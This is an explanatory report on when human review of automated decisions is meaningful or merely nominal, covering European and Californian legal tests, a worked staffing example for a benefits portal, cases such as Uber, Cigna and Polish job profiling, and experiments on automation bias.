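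The draft's section on the human covers what a person can contribute that an algorithm can't. An algorithm might treat an unusually large amount as a sign of fraud when a person would see at once that someone had misplaced a comma. It might also draw the wrong conclusion from an address field that an applicant left blank because the authorities protect her address. The reviewer needs room to consider such facts and, where necessary, to contact the applicant, as well as a general understanding of how the algorithm reaches its results. When no one person can master both the subject and the algorithm, the regulator suggests a team.

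Technology and design covers what the screen shows and how it influences the reviewer's judgment. Process covers when the reviewer steps in, and the reviewer's workload, authority and support. Governance covers training, testing and monitoring. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the authority asks organisations in the final version to monitor measures such as the override rate, which is the share of reviewed cases in which the reviewer departs from the recommendation.

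California's privacy regulator has defined human involvement in binding rules for businesses. The state approved the rules in September 2025, and the duties on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027 (Rijo 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). Under these rules, a person is involved in a decision if she knows how to interpret and use the technology's output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on her analysis. A business that makes a significant decision about someone without such a person must meet the duties on automated decisions. The rules would not cover a public agency like the portal's, but the definition is short enough for any deployer to use as a first check.

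### What the law obliges organisations to provide

These tests determine whether a decision counts as automated. Other laws directly require organisations to equip the people who oversee their systems.

The EU AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the supplier and the deployer. Under Article 14, the supplier must design the system so that the person overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, understand what it can and can't do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, decide not to use or follow it, and stop the system. Under Article 26(2), the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

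Sterz and colleagues find most of their conditions in these articles. The powers to override and stop the system correspond to causal power and self-control, and the duty to enable understanding corresponds to epistemic access. Fitting intentions have almost no counterpart, because the law regulates people's actions rather than their motives. Sterz and colleagues also note that the list in Article 14 covers the system's output but omits its input. This gap matters on the portal, where a reviewer may understand the score and still miss that the software misread the bank statement.

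With the duties divided, either organisation can also defeat the other's efforts. The supplier can build an override button, but only the agency can give reviewers permission and time to use it. Even experienced caseworkers hired by the agency may find that the supplier's dashboard doesn't let them open the applicant's documents. Before it signs the contract, the agency should therefore settle what reviewers will be able to see and do.

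The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further for people who find work through an app, such as drivers and couriers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Article 10 requires platforms to have enough staff for effective oversight, with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. It also protects those staff from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for overriding a decision. Of these laws, the directive comes closest to protecting a reviewer's intentions, because someone who fears for her job has a strong reason to agree with the software.

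Article 10 also requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Xinhua reported in *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) that the Dutch regulator fined Uber in August 2026 for practices between 2018 and 2022, before the Directive. Uber's systems could automatically suspend drivers suspected of fraud or with low customer ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. The regulator's deputy chair said that a human should have reviewed these decisions first. Uber said it would appeal. The regulator relied on the GDPR, which has exceptions that Article 10 does not allow for account suspensions.

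California's SB 947, signed on 30 September 2026 and in force from 1 July 2027, requires employers to have a human reviewer corroborate an automated output if they primarily rely on it. Corroborating sounds more demanding than reviewing. A manager can review a low productivity score by reading it carefully, but corroborating it, in the ordinary sense of the word, requires evidence from another source. The weak point is the word "primarily", which leaves as much room for argument as "draws strongly" does in the SCHUFA judgment, since an employer may say that the output was only one factor among several.

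### Where the tests disagree

All of these texts require the reviewer to have authority to change the outcome, but they differ on how far the reviewer has to look beyond the material the model used. In the ICO's example, a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and a manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. The ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement. In the Dutch regulator's example, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker who clocked in late, and the person reviewing the flag notices that he had a dentist's appointment that day. A manager who looked only at the clocking-in data would satisfy the ICO's example but would not learn about the appointment.

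The Dutch draft warns that a decision may still count as solely automated if the reviewer is not free to judge whether other information is relevant. California's privacy rules also require her to analyse any other relevant information. These versions suit the portal better because some of its worst errors will come from facts that have no field on the form. But Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens notes that a request for more information can itself burden the applicant, so the reviewer should ask only when the answer could change the result.

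The tests also differ on time. The ICO's five criteria and California's definition don't mention it, although a reviewer with too little time will struggle to meet either. The Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, treats workload as a separate topic. It says that less time makes the review less meaningful, but that there is "no ideal time unit" because the time needed depends on the context. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, is more specific. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during oversight work, and breaks for people who make high-stakes or distressing decisions. Unlike the daily targets that the Dutch regulator warns about, a maximum workload doesn't give reviewers a reason to hurry.

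The EDPS also wants at least two people to independently check decisions with legal effects. None of the other tests requires this in general. The checklist is a tool for self-assessment and does not establish whether an institution complies with the law, so an agency could reasonably use a second reviewer only for its most serious cases.

The ICO insists that every decision be considered individually, which is hard to reconcile with what overseers say about the work. Most participants in the workshops run by Faas and colleagues began by checking every test but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or on the kinds of error they had learned to expect. However, they had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or just under 15 seconds each, and almost any thorough method would be frustrating at that speed. Their complaint is therefore a better argument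 for giving overseers more time than for letting them skip cases. Skipping cases also means that some students are graded without any human involvement, however sensibly the overseer chooses which tests to check.

### One set of requirements for the portal

Where the tests differ, an agency that meets the most demanding one will usually satisfy the others too. The table applies this to the portal and groups the requirements by the four conditions.

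| Condition | What the portal's reviewer needs | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | No notice goes out before she decides. She can approve, refuse or ask for more information, and she can have the model paused if it seems to be failing. | ICO, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, AI Act, EDPS |
| Epistemic access | She sees the form, the documents and the reasons for the score. She knows the scheme's rules and the model's known weaknesses, and she can contact the applicant. | ICO, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, California's privacy rules, AI Act |
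| Self-control | She has a maximum number of cases per shift, regular breaks and no other tasks while she reviews. | Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, EDPS |
| Fitting intentions | She has no target for closing or confirming cases, and nobody penalises her for an honest override. | Platform Work Directive, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, EDPS |

The EDPS includes the power to pause the model because a caseworker may be the first to notice that something is wrong with the whole system. If 40 refusals in a row show an income of zero, the software has probably stopped reading bank statements, and overturning the refusals one by one would waste time. The agency also needs a rule for disagreements, such as having a senior caseworker decide when two reviewers differ.

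### How many reviewers the portal needs

Most of these requirements take time, so the agency has to work out how many reviewers it needs. Suppose a reviewer takes ten minutes to read an application with its documents and two more to record how she decided. At 12 minutes a case, the 300 recommended refusals take 60 hours a week. The agency therefore needs two reviewers with 30 hours of casework each, which leaves the rest of the week for training, breaks and discussing difficult cases. Over five days, each reviewer handles 30 cases a day, which the agency can set as the daily maximum.

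If the agency gave all 1,000 applications to one reviewer with the same 30 hours, she would have 108 seconds for each. The agency might do this so that it could announce that a person reviews every application. In 108 seconds she would have to read the form, open the bank statement, compare the two, consider whether anything unusual explains the figures and record her decision. Reviewing all 1,000 properly would take 200 hours a week, or nearly seven reviewers.

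Reviewers would also find fewer errors in those extra hours. If they caught every mistake, they would correct 60 wrong refusals in the 60 hours spent on refusals, or one per hour. Reviewing the 700 recommended approvals would take 140 hours and correct 35 errors, or one every four hours. Real reviewers will miss some errors in both groups, but the comparison supports reviewing refusals first.

Two reviewers are enough only in a normal week. If one is ill, the other can handle 150 cases, and the agency must either make the other 150 people wait or cut the time for each case to six minutes. It needs at least one more trained person who can step in. If reviewers phone one in ten of these applicants for 15 minutes each, that adds seven and a half hours a week. If the agency followed the EDPS and had two people independently review every refusal, it would need 120 hours a week and four reviewers.

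The EDPS would probably object to the portal however many reviewers it had. It warns in its checklist that a system which needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm has a flawed design, and that nobody should put it into use until they have dealt with the risks. With one in five of its refusals wrong, the portal looks like such a system. The agency should press the supplier for a better model, but it shouldn't expect one to save much on staff. If the supplier halved the wrong refusals to 30 and the model recommended approving the other 30 applicants, 270 refusals would remain, and reviewing them would still take 54 hours a week. Thirty fewer households would depend on a reviewer noticing the mistake, but only one case in nine would contain an error, instead of one in five, and reviewers find it harder to stay alert when errors are rarer.

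## How a human decision becomes nominal

Human review is nominal when a person formally decides but in practice passes on the model's recommendation. An organisation can arrive at this through small changes that each seem sensible at the time. The agency that runs the example portal could hire two trained reviewers, give them 12 minutes for each refusal and still have hardly any real review a year later, even though every refusal notice would carry a reviewer's name.

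### From a full review to a click

Suppose a hard winter doubles applications to 2,000 a week. The model now recommends refusing 600 people, 120 of them wrongly. The agency has promised everyone an answer within a week and can't afford more staff, so its two reviewers still have 60 hours between them, or six minutes for each recommended refusal.

The supplier offers to sort the queue by score. The reviewers start with the applicants who only just missed the cut-off, because they expect most of the mistakes to be there. They give the first 250 cases the full 12 minutes each, which takes 50 hours. That leaves ten hours for the other 350, or less than two minutes each. This works if errors cluster near the cut-off. But if the software misreads a bank statement and adds a zero to an applicant's savings, her very low score will put her case at the bottom of the queue. If errors occur evenly across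 the queue, 70 of the 120 wrong refusals are among those 350 cases.

After a few months, the reviewers report that they seldom find a mistake among the low scores, partly because they barely look at those applications. The supplier adds a button that confirms a page of 50 refusals at once. The 350 cases now take ten minutes a week instead of ten hours, and the reviewers use the saved time for borderline applicants.

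Finally, the agency stops asking reviewers for a record when they confirm a refusal. It still asks for a written explanation when they overturn one, because it then has to pay a grant and an auditor may ask about the decision. This gives an unsure reviewer a small but constant reason to confirm the refusal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends requiring a reason for agreement as well as disagreement, and auditing a sample of the agreements for rubber-stamping.

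Workload is one cause. Review can also become "ceremonial" when the output is fluent enough, according to *LAAF* (2026), a framework for holding applications built on language models accountable. If the portal gave reviewers a well-written summary of each application, they might read it instead of the bank statement, and a summary based on a misread statement would be just as convincing as an accurate one.

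Nobody at the agency has decided to stop reviewing refusals, but two reviewers have 600 cases between them. If a newspaper finds a family that lost its home after a wrong refusal, the log will contain the reviewer's name and the time she pressed the button, but not her caseload.

### Missing and nominal reviewers

A reviewer is missing if a decision takes effect without anyone having to act on the case, and nominal if someone has to act but only passes on the recommendation. In either case, the law can treat the decision as solely automated. A missing reviewer is easier to detect because the log shows that nobody acted, whereas a nominal review can leave the same log entries as a careful one.

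An organisation that has no reviewer can appoint one, but adding a second reviewer with the same workload and the same screen won't make a nominal review real. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer lacks the practical capacity for independent judgment. It argues that organisations should explicitly test what the reviewer has the power to do, rather than merely claim to have a human in the loop.

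### Uber's drivers

Uber has faced rulings about both nominal and missing human reviewers. The Dutch regulator fined it €824,990,000 in August 2026, following complaints from 171 French drivers. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a summary by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and in temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings.

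Uber disputed the regulator's decision, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The company called the fine disproportionate and said its policies include human review and a chance to dispute a suspension. It also said suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it had never automated a permanent deactivation, and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021.

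The length of a suspension and the number of drivers affect how much harm Uber did, but not whether a person took part in the decisions. Uber's denial that it automated permanent deactivations matters more because it directly contradicts the regulator's finding. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber has stopped the violations and has appealed, and no court has given a final decision.

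In an earlier case, Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud without any personal contact, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The drivers wanted to know how Uber had reached its decisions. Personnel Today reports that Uber argued human teams had reviewed the decisions. The lower court agreed, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding in April 2023. Fountain Court, a barristers' chambers, quotes the judges' view that the reviews were little more than "a purely symbolic act", which meant the decisions were solely automated.

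The court also refused to let Uber cite trade secrets to withhold information needed to explain the decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*. Later that year, a district court found that Uber had not complied with the order in two drivers' cases. The penalties came to €584,000, according to the drivers' union ADCU in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*.

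The two rulings appear consistent, because the fine does not cover permanent deactivations for fraud, which Uber says its staff always reviewed, and the 2023 judgment seems to concern such reviews. Having a review team did not help Uber in court, because the judges looked at what the team had done.

### Red, amber and green candidates

In its March 2026 report on some 30 employers, the ICO found both problems in British recruitment. Typically, software scored each candidate for "fit", and hiring managers viewed the scores on a dashboard and chose by hand who would advance. But the employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too much on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

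In the report's case study, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green, and the manager can open the candidate's answers. She was trained to review every score, but in practice she concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the rejections of red candidates as solely automated.

The manager has much of what the tests of meaningful involvement require, since she can see the answers and could presumably have put a red candidate through. However, she didn't consider whether red was the right result for that candidate. Her careful work on the green candidates doesn't make up for this, because the ICO wants meaningful involvement in the decision about each candidate. Filling a single vacancy can therefore involve a human decision to hire one person and automated decisions to reject others.

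A manager who glances at a red label and clicks "reject" is reacting to the tool's judgment. Managers skimmed applications long before they had software, but a manager who skims a CV is at least reacting to something the candidate wrote, so even a hasty judgment is her own.

Employers also choose which qualities a tool should reward, such as adaptability, and how much weight to give each. The ICO doesn't count this or other design work as human involvement, because it happens long before the tool assesses anyone. By the same reasoning, the manager who set the portal's cut-off score influenced every refusal without reviewing any.

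The ICO says employers can either involve a person meaningfully in every decision or accept that some decisions are automated and apply the legal safeguards. Some employers have no reviewer for rejections. The report cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff by Zinc, a company that sells background checks, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely.

### Signing in bulk at Cigna

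Nominal review is older than today's machine learning. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described PXDX, a system that Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, had introduced more than a decade earlier. The software compared each claim with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for each illness and flagged any mismatch. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds, so Cigna's doctors signed the refusals.

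Cigna's doctors signed refusals in batches, without opening the patients' files. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to do 50. Over two months in 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work; at the portal's 12 minutes a case, it would have taken 60,000. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months. Every month, Cigna sent its doctors a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

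State rules required a doctor to be involved, which helps to explain why Cigna had doctors sign refusals that they reviewed in name only. The executive who led the system's development told ProPublica that requiring doctors to review each refusal by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more of them.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that no patient went without care because the reviews took place after treatment. A former executive found the explanation about faster payment implausible, because Cigna had previously been paying these claims. The point about care is fair, but a patient could still receive an unexpected bill for several hundred dollars.

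Few patients were likely to expose the errors. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% would appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no earlier record of the deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test.

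### What Polish job counsellors decided

In 2014, Poland introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles. About a third ended up in the third profile, which excluded them from most forms of help. The software calculated the profile from answers to 24 questions. Counsellors at the job centre could change it, but did so in 0.58% of cases, according to ministry figures reported in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska.

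The design discouraged counsellors from changing a profile. They had to justify each change in writing, and the screen warned them that the system recorded every change. Each counsellor was responsible for 234 unemployed people on average, and in December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* adds that staff feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. Still, almost half of the counsellors had changed a profile at least once.

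The counsellors also entered the answers, an influence that the figure of 0.58% doesn't measure. One question asked why a person found it hard to take up work, and its 22 possible answers didn't include homelessness. For a homeless person, one counsellor chose "too much competition" if she thought the problem was the missing address, and "lack of job search skills" if she thought it was hygiene. Another approach was to make sure that such a person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. The counsellors' review of the result was therefore often nominal, but they had real power over the information behind it. The unemployed person couldn't see which answers the counsellor had ticked and had no right to appeal against the profile.

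Practice also varied between offices. According to HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), many clerks treated the computer's profile as final, while others treated it as one part of a broader diagnosis or adjusted it to what the person wanted. A later study of the same system, *How Context Matters*, attributes the quality of oversight to policy, organisation, professionalism and technology, as well as the limits of human attention stressed in earlier research. The government decided to scrap the system by December 2019, after Poland's Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have determined what data the system used.

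### Who controls the outcome and who takes the blame

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, calls systems "quasi-automation" when they are automated except for a person who rubber-stamps the results. His examples include border guards, who have on average 12 seconds to judge a traveller, and Facebook's content moderators, who had a few seconds for each post. Wagner wanted lawmakers to extend laws that apply only to full automation so that they also cover these systems. The UK's new definition of a solely automated decision moves toward this.

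Wagner treats quasi-automation as a matter of degree and proposes seven criteria for it. A system is more likely to be quasi-automated if the person overseeing it has little time, few qualifications for the task, little support or too little information. It is also more likely if that person has to adapt to the system, carries heavy legal liability for its failures, or lacks the authority to change its results. Wagner adds that the person should regularly use this authority.

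Liability is the least obvious criterion for judging whether a human decision is nominal. An organisation that gives a reviewer little control but a lot of liability may be employing her mainly to take responsibility when the system fails. Regular disagreement with the model is a less reliable criterion, since even a perfect reviewer would rarely disagree with a very accurate model.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines blame in well-known accidents involving automated systems and in the media coverage of them. Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame and so protects the technological system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A newspaper column, also titled *Moral crumple zones*, applies the term to the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France plane and the safety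 driver in an Uber car.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green describes how Detroit police arrested a man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but he holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible because they put the system into use.

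Together, the two concepts explain why nominal review can last. It saves the organisation the cost of real review and leaves an employee to blame when something goes wrong. Disciplining or retraining that employee does not change the workload or the screen, so the next reviewer is likely to make the same mistakes.

### Does oversight excuse a bad tool?

Green goes further and argues that requiring human oversight can itself do harm. He examined 41 policies from around the world and concluded that they ask people to judge when an algorithm is wrong, which most research suggests people can't do reliably.

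If Green is right about people's abilities, the policies can also do harm by making officials more willing to adopt a flawed algorithm, because they expect a person to check the results. Officials can then praise the algorithm for being better than people and, when critics object, point to the person in charge. Austria's employment service, for example, promoted its algorithm as objective and precise but also described it as merely a "second opinion" that staff would review.

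Green finds a similar contradiction in *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending in sentencing. The court relied on judges' discretion to guard against errors, and it upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But there is no reason to use the score unless it is allowed to change sentences, in which case its errors matter. In Green's view, an agency that expects its staff to frequently override an algorithm should improve it or stop using it.

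One objection to removing the person is that it removes the last check before a wrong decision takes effect. In Michigan, fraud findings that a person had reviewed were wrong much less often than the automatic ones, although the two groups of cases may not be comparable. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

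More recent evidence also suggests that reviewers don't always defer. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The workers disregarded middling scores but paid attention to very high or low ones. When they departed from a score, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to past data and particular risk factors. This shows that they considered the tool's weaknesses, but it doesn't show that their decisions were better than the scores.

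Green would have an agency justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would have to be able to review that justification, and the agency would need approval before using the algorithm. He prefers these requirements to simply dropping human oversight.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they apply at different times. Before the portal opens, the agency should not accept a model that is wrong in one refusal out of five just because a reviewer will check its decisions. Once the portal is running, a reviewer who catches only ten of the 60 wrong refusals in a normal week still helps ten households, so dismissing her would harm them. But if she confirms everything, dismissing her removes no protection. The agency would then have to admit that it refuses people automatically and, in Britain, give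 them the safeguards that apply to automated decisions.

### Signs that an outsider can recognise

An applicant, journalist or court seldom sees a reviewer at work, but nominal review leaves signs, which the table lists. Each can have an innocent explanation, so several together are more convincing than one.

| Sign | Where to look | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff have too little time for the number of decisions | Staffing and case figures, internal scorecards | Many of the cases are very simple |
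| Decisions come in batches or within minutes of an application | Times on notices that several people compare | The office holds finished decisions and sends them together |
| Only disagreement needs a written reason | Manuals, training material, pictures of the screen | Staff record their agreement somewhere else |
| Reviewers hardly ever change a result | Official statistics, audits | The model is accurate, or staff influence the result earlier, as in Poland |
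| The notice gives vague reasons and nobody contacted the person | The notice itself | A careful reviewer had to use a poor template |
| The organisation can't show what the reviewer considered | Its answers to a request for personal data or to a court | It keeps poor records |

How the organisation talks about its reviewers can be another sign. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare the phrase "human in the loop" to the environmental claims companies make to look greener than they are. They suggest asking whether the person takes part in real decisions or only in training the model, what effect the person is supposed to have, and whether anyone has evidence of it.

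Human review can be nominal for many cases even when the overall figures look good. In the portal's hard winter, two reviewers spend 60 hours on 600 refusals, so the agency can truthfully report an average of six minutes for each. If they catch every error among the 250 borderline cases, they overturn 50 refusals, or about 8% of the total, which also suggests that they are paying attention. Yet the other 350 applicants get less than two seconds each. To find that out, an outsider has to ask for the review times and the number of changed results separately for high and low scores.

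## What experiments show about people who check machine recommendations

Reviewers who have enough time and authority may still miss a model's mistakes. Researchers have tested this by giving people biased or wrong recommendations on purpose, and by studying offices where software had already produced wrong ones. In some studies people accepted most of the errors, and in others they corrected many.

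### Following too much, too little or selectively

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough scrutiny, even against other evidence. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of error that it causes. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation, as when a reviewer on the example portal confirms a refusal although the bank statement shows that the applicant qualifies. An omission error is failing to act because the machine raised no alarm, as when the reviewer overlooks a forged statement because the software didn't flag it.

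The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, which Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, defines as an unwillingness to accept advice or decisions made by algorithms. It often begins when people see an algorithm make a mistake. A reviewer who has it will overturn correct refusals along with wrong ones. But Antoniou found no sign of it when online participants judged answers to economic questions.

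Selective adherence means following the machine's advice when it fits one's stereotypes. A reviewer who thinks young men are careless with money might immediately confirm the machine's recommendations to refuse them but examine its other refusals closely, and her override rate could still look normal.

In a working office, it is hard to tell any of these from good judgment because nobody knows the right answer in every case. The supplier and the deployer may also disagree about what a fair outcome would be. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* concludes that expert testimony is, for now, the only workable way to prove automation bias. Researchers have an advantage over courts because they can show different recommendations to different people and compare their decisions.

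### Biased recommendations in hiring and lending

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, studied how 528 online participants in the United States selected job candidates for interview. Each scenario had five male candidates. Four were qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. Participants had four minutes to pick three people, so anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to favour one group. They first chose without AI, then with simulated AI recommendations that had no, moderate or severe bias.

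Participants favoured each group about equally often when they had no AI recommendations or neutral ones. When the AI recommended only White candidates for a well-paid job, participants favoured White candidates 90% of the time. When it recommended only non-White candidates, participants favoured them just as often. The moderate level of bias was based on tests of three real language models, and at that level participants' choices did not differ significantly from the AI's. When the AI was severely biased against White candidates, even participants who rated its recommendations as poor were 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates for well-paid jobs.

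These are large effects, but the researchers had matched the four qualified candidates for quality, so nothing in the CVs contradicted the AI. A participant who couldn't choose between four good candidates and used the recommendation as a tie-breaker made no mistake in any single case. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people ignore signs of an error. It is much better evidence that reviewers can miss a bias spread over many close decisions, because each decision looks reasonable and the bias is visible only in the totals.

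Professionals followed the machine far less in an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each made 12 choices between two applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums for five minutes or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well on the sums or repaid a lot.

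Some professionals decided alone, while others had either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned people with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but this made no difference to how closely they followed it. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, whichever AI they had. Most would have earned more by following the AI every time.

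The AI's influence was weak, but it still changed whom the professionals chose. Those who decided without AI tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

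Gaudeul and colleagues interpret their result as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. That fits the low rate of agreement, but applicants could still lose jobs because of the generic AI's preference for men, even if recruiters mostly ignored it. Participants probably gave some weight to the AI's grade and decided much as they would have anyway, rather than showing selective adherence. Gaudeul and colleagues do report that professionals followed the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences, but participants' own preferences affected their choices equally with and without AI.

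Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, whose research Gaudeul and colleagues build on, tested selective adherence more directly. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that contradicted other evidence. They followed the algorithm no more than the expert. In a second experiment, participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whatever the prediction's source. When the researchers repeated the test with Dutch civil servants, soon after a scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, they did not find this pattern. They suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

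These experiments compared people's trust in a machine with their trust in a human adviser, and found no automation bias in the narrow sense of trusting the machine more. Someone who defers to every confident adviser, human or machine, would show no bias by this measure but would still confirm the portal's wrong refusals.

### Call screeners who saw the wrong scores

The best-known evidence that reviewers catch errors comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare hotline screeners decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20, using public records to predict later harm. If the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home was 18 or more, a screener needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that some live database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool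 had displayed scores that were too high or too low.

De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores the tool should have displayed and compared them with the screeners' decisions. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners sent for investigation almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Reports that should have scored 18 or more were about equally likely to lead to an investigation whatever score the screener saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

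After the tool was introduced, the screeners investigated 71% of the reports that belonged in the top band, up from 58%, so they had not simply ignored it. They also seem to have been right to doubt the low scores. In the 11 to 15 band, social workers who visited the families offered services in more than half of the investigated cases where the score was too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases.

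Screeners were better at protecting children whose risk the tool had understated than at sparing families an unnecessary investigation when it had overstated the risk. They investigated 57% of the reports that the tool had wrongly placed in the top band, compared with 66% of all reports shown in that band. In lower bands, an inflated score made little difference to their decisions.

The study has two weaknesses. The fault was often mild, and the "correct" score was only the model's prediction from the right data, so it could also be wrong. But the screeners were trained staff handling real reports of abuse, and they did not know that anyone would later check how they had responded to wrong scores.

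### Field trials since then

Two randomised trials have since tested similar tools in American child protection. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) gave workers an algorithm's support in a trial of 4,681 cases. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%, and the agency placed fewer Black children under surveillance. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* describes a 14-month trial of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, in which supervisors received a risk score alongside the usual records. The supervisors directed more services and foster placements to the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell.

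Both trials compared people who had a score with people who didn't. They are good evidence that a score can help trained staff, but they can't show how many of the algorithm's errors the staff corrected, or whether the algorithm alone would have done as well.

Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, compared caseworkers with the algorithm alone at Sweden's public employment service. The algorithm predicts how likely a jobseeker is to find work and recommends support programmes for those with the poorest prospects. A caseworker then talks to the jobseeker and decides. Jobseekers choose a time slot and the service assigns caseworkers to slots more or less at random, so Rambjer could estimate what would have happened if caseworkers had always followed the algorithm.

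The caseworkers' changes made the results worse. If staff reserve the programmes for people who most need them, the people left to search alone should find work fairly easily. But this group's employment rate was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been under the algorithm, and only one caseworker in five did better than the algorithm on this measure. Overall employment was also lower among jobseekers whose caseworkers departed from the recommendations more often.

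Poor judgment doesn't fully explain this. Caseworkers had to record a reason for departing from a recommendation, and when they wrote that someone had good prospects, they were right more often than chance. Rambjer suspects that they were also pursuing aims of their own. For example, the algorithm recommended programmes to immigrants more often than their prospects justified, and caseworkers, who may have believed they were correcting an unfair model, shifted places towards people born in Sweden. Employment then fell among the Swedish-born and stayed the same among immigrants.

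### People and machines together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many experiments. It covers 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 and compares people using AI both with people working alone and with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 newer papers, only on generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. The results are in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of results. A g of 0.2 is usually called small and 0.5 medium.

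| | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Results combined | 370 | 1,955, of which 171 also tested the AI alone |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | 0.64 better | 0.53 better |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two | 0.23 worse | 0.35 worse |

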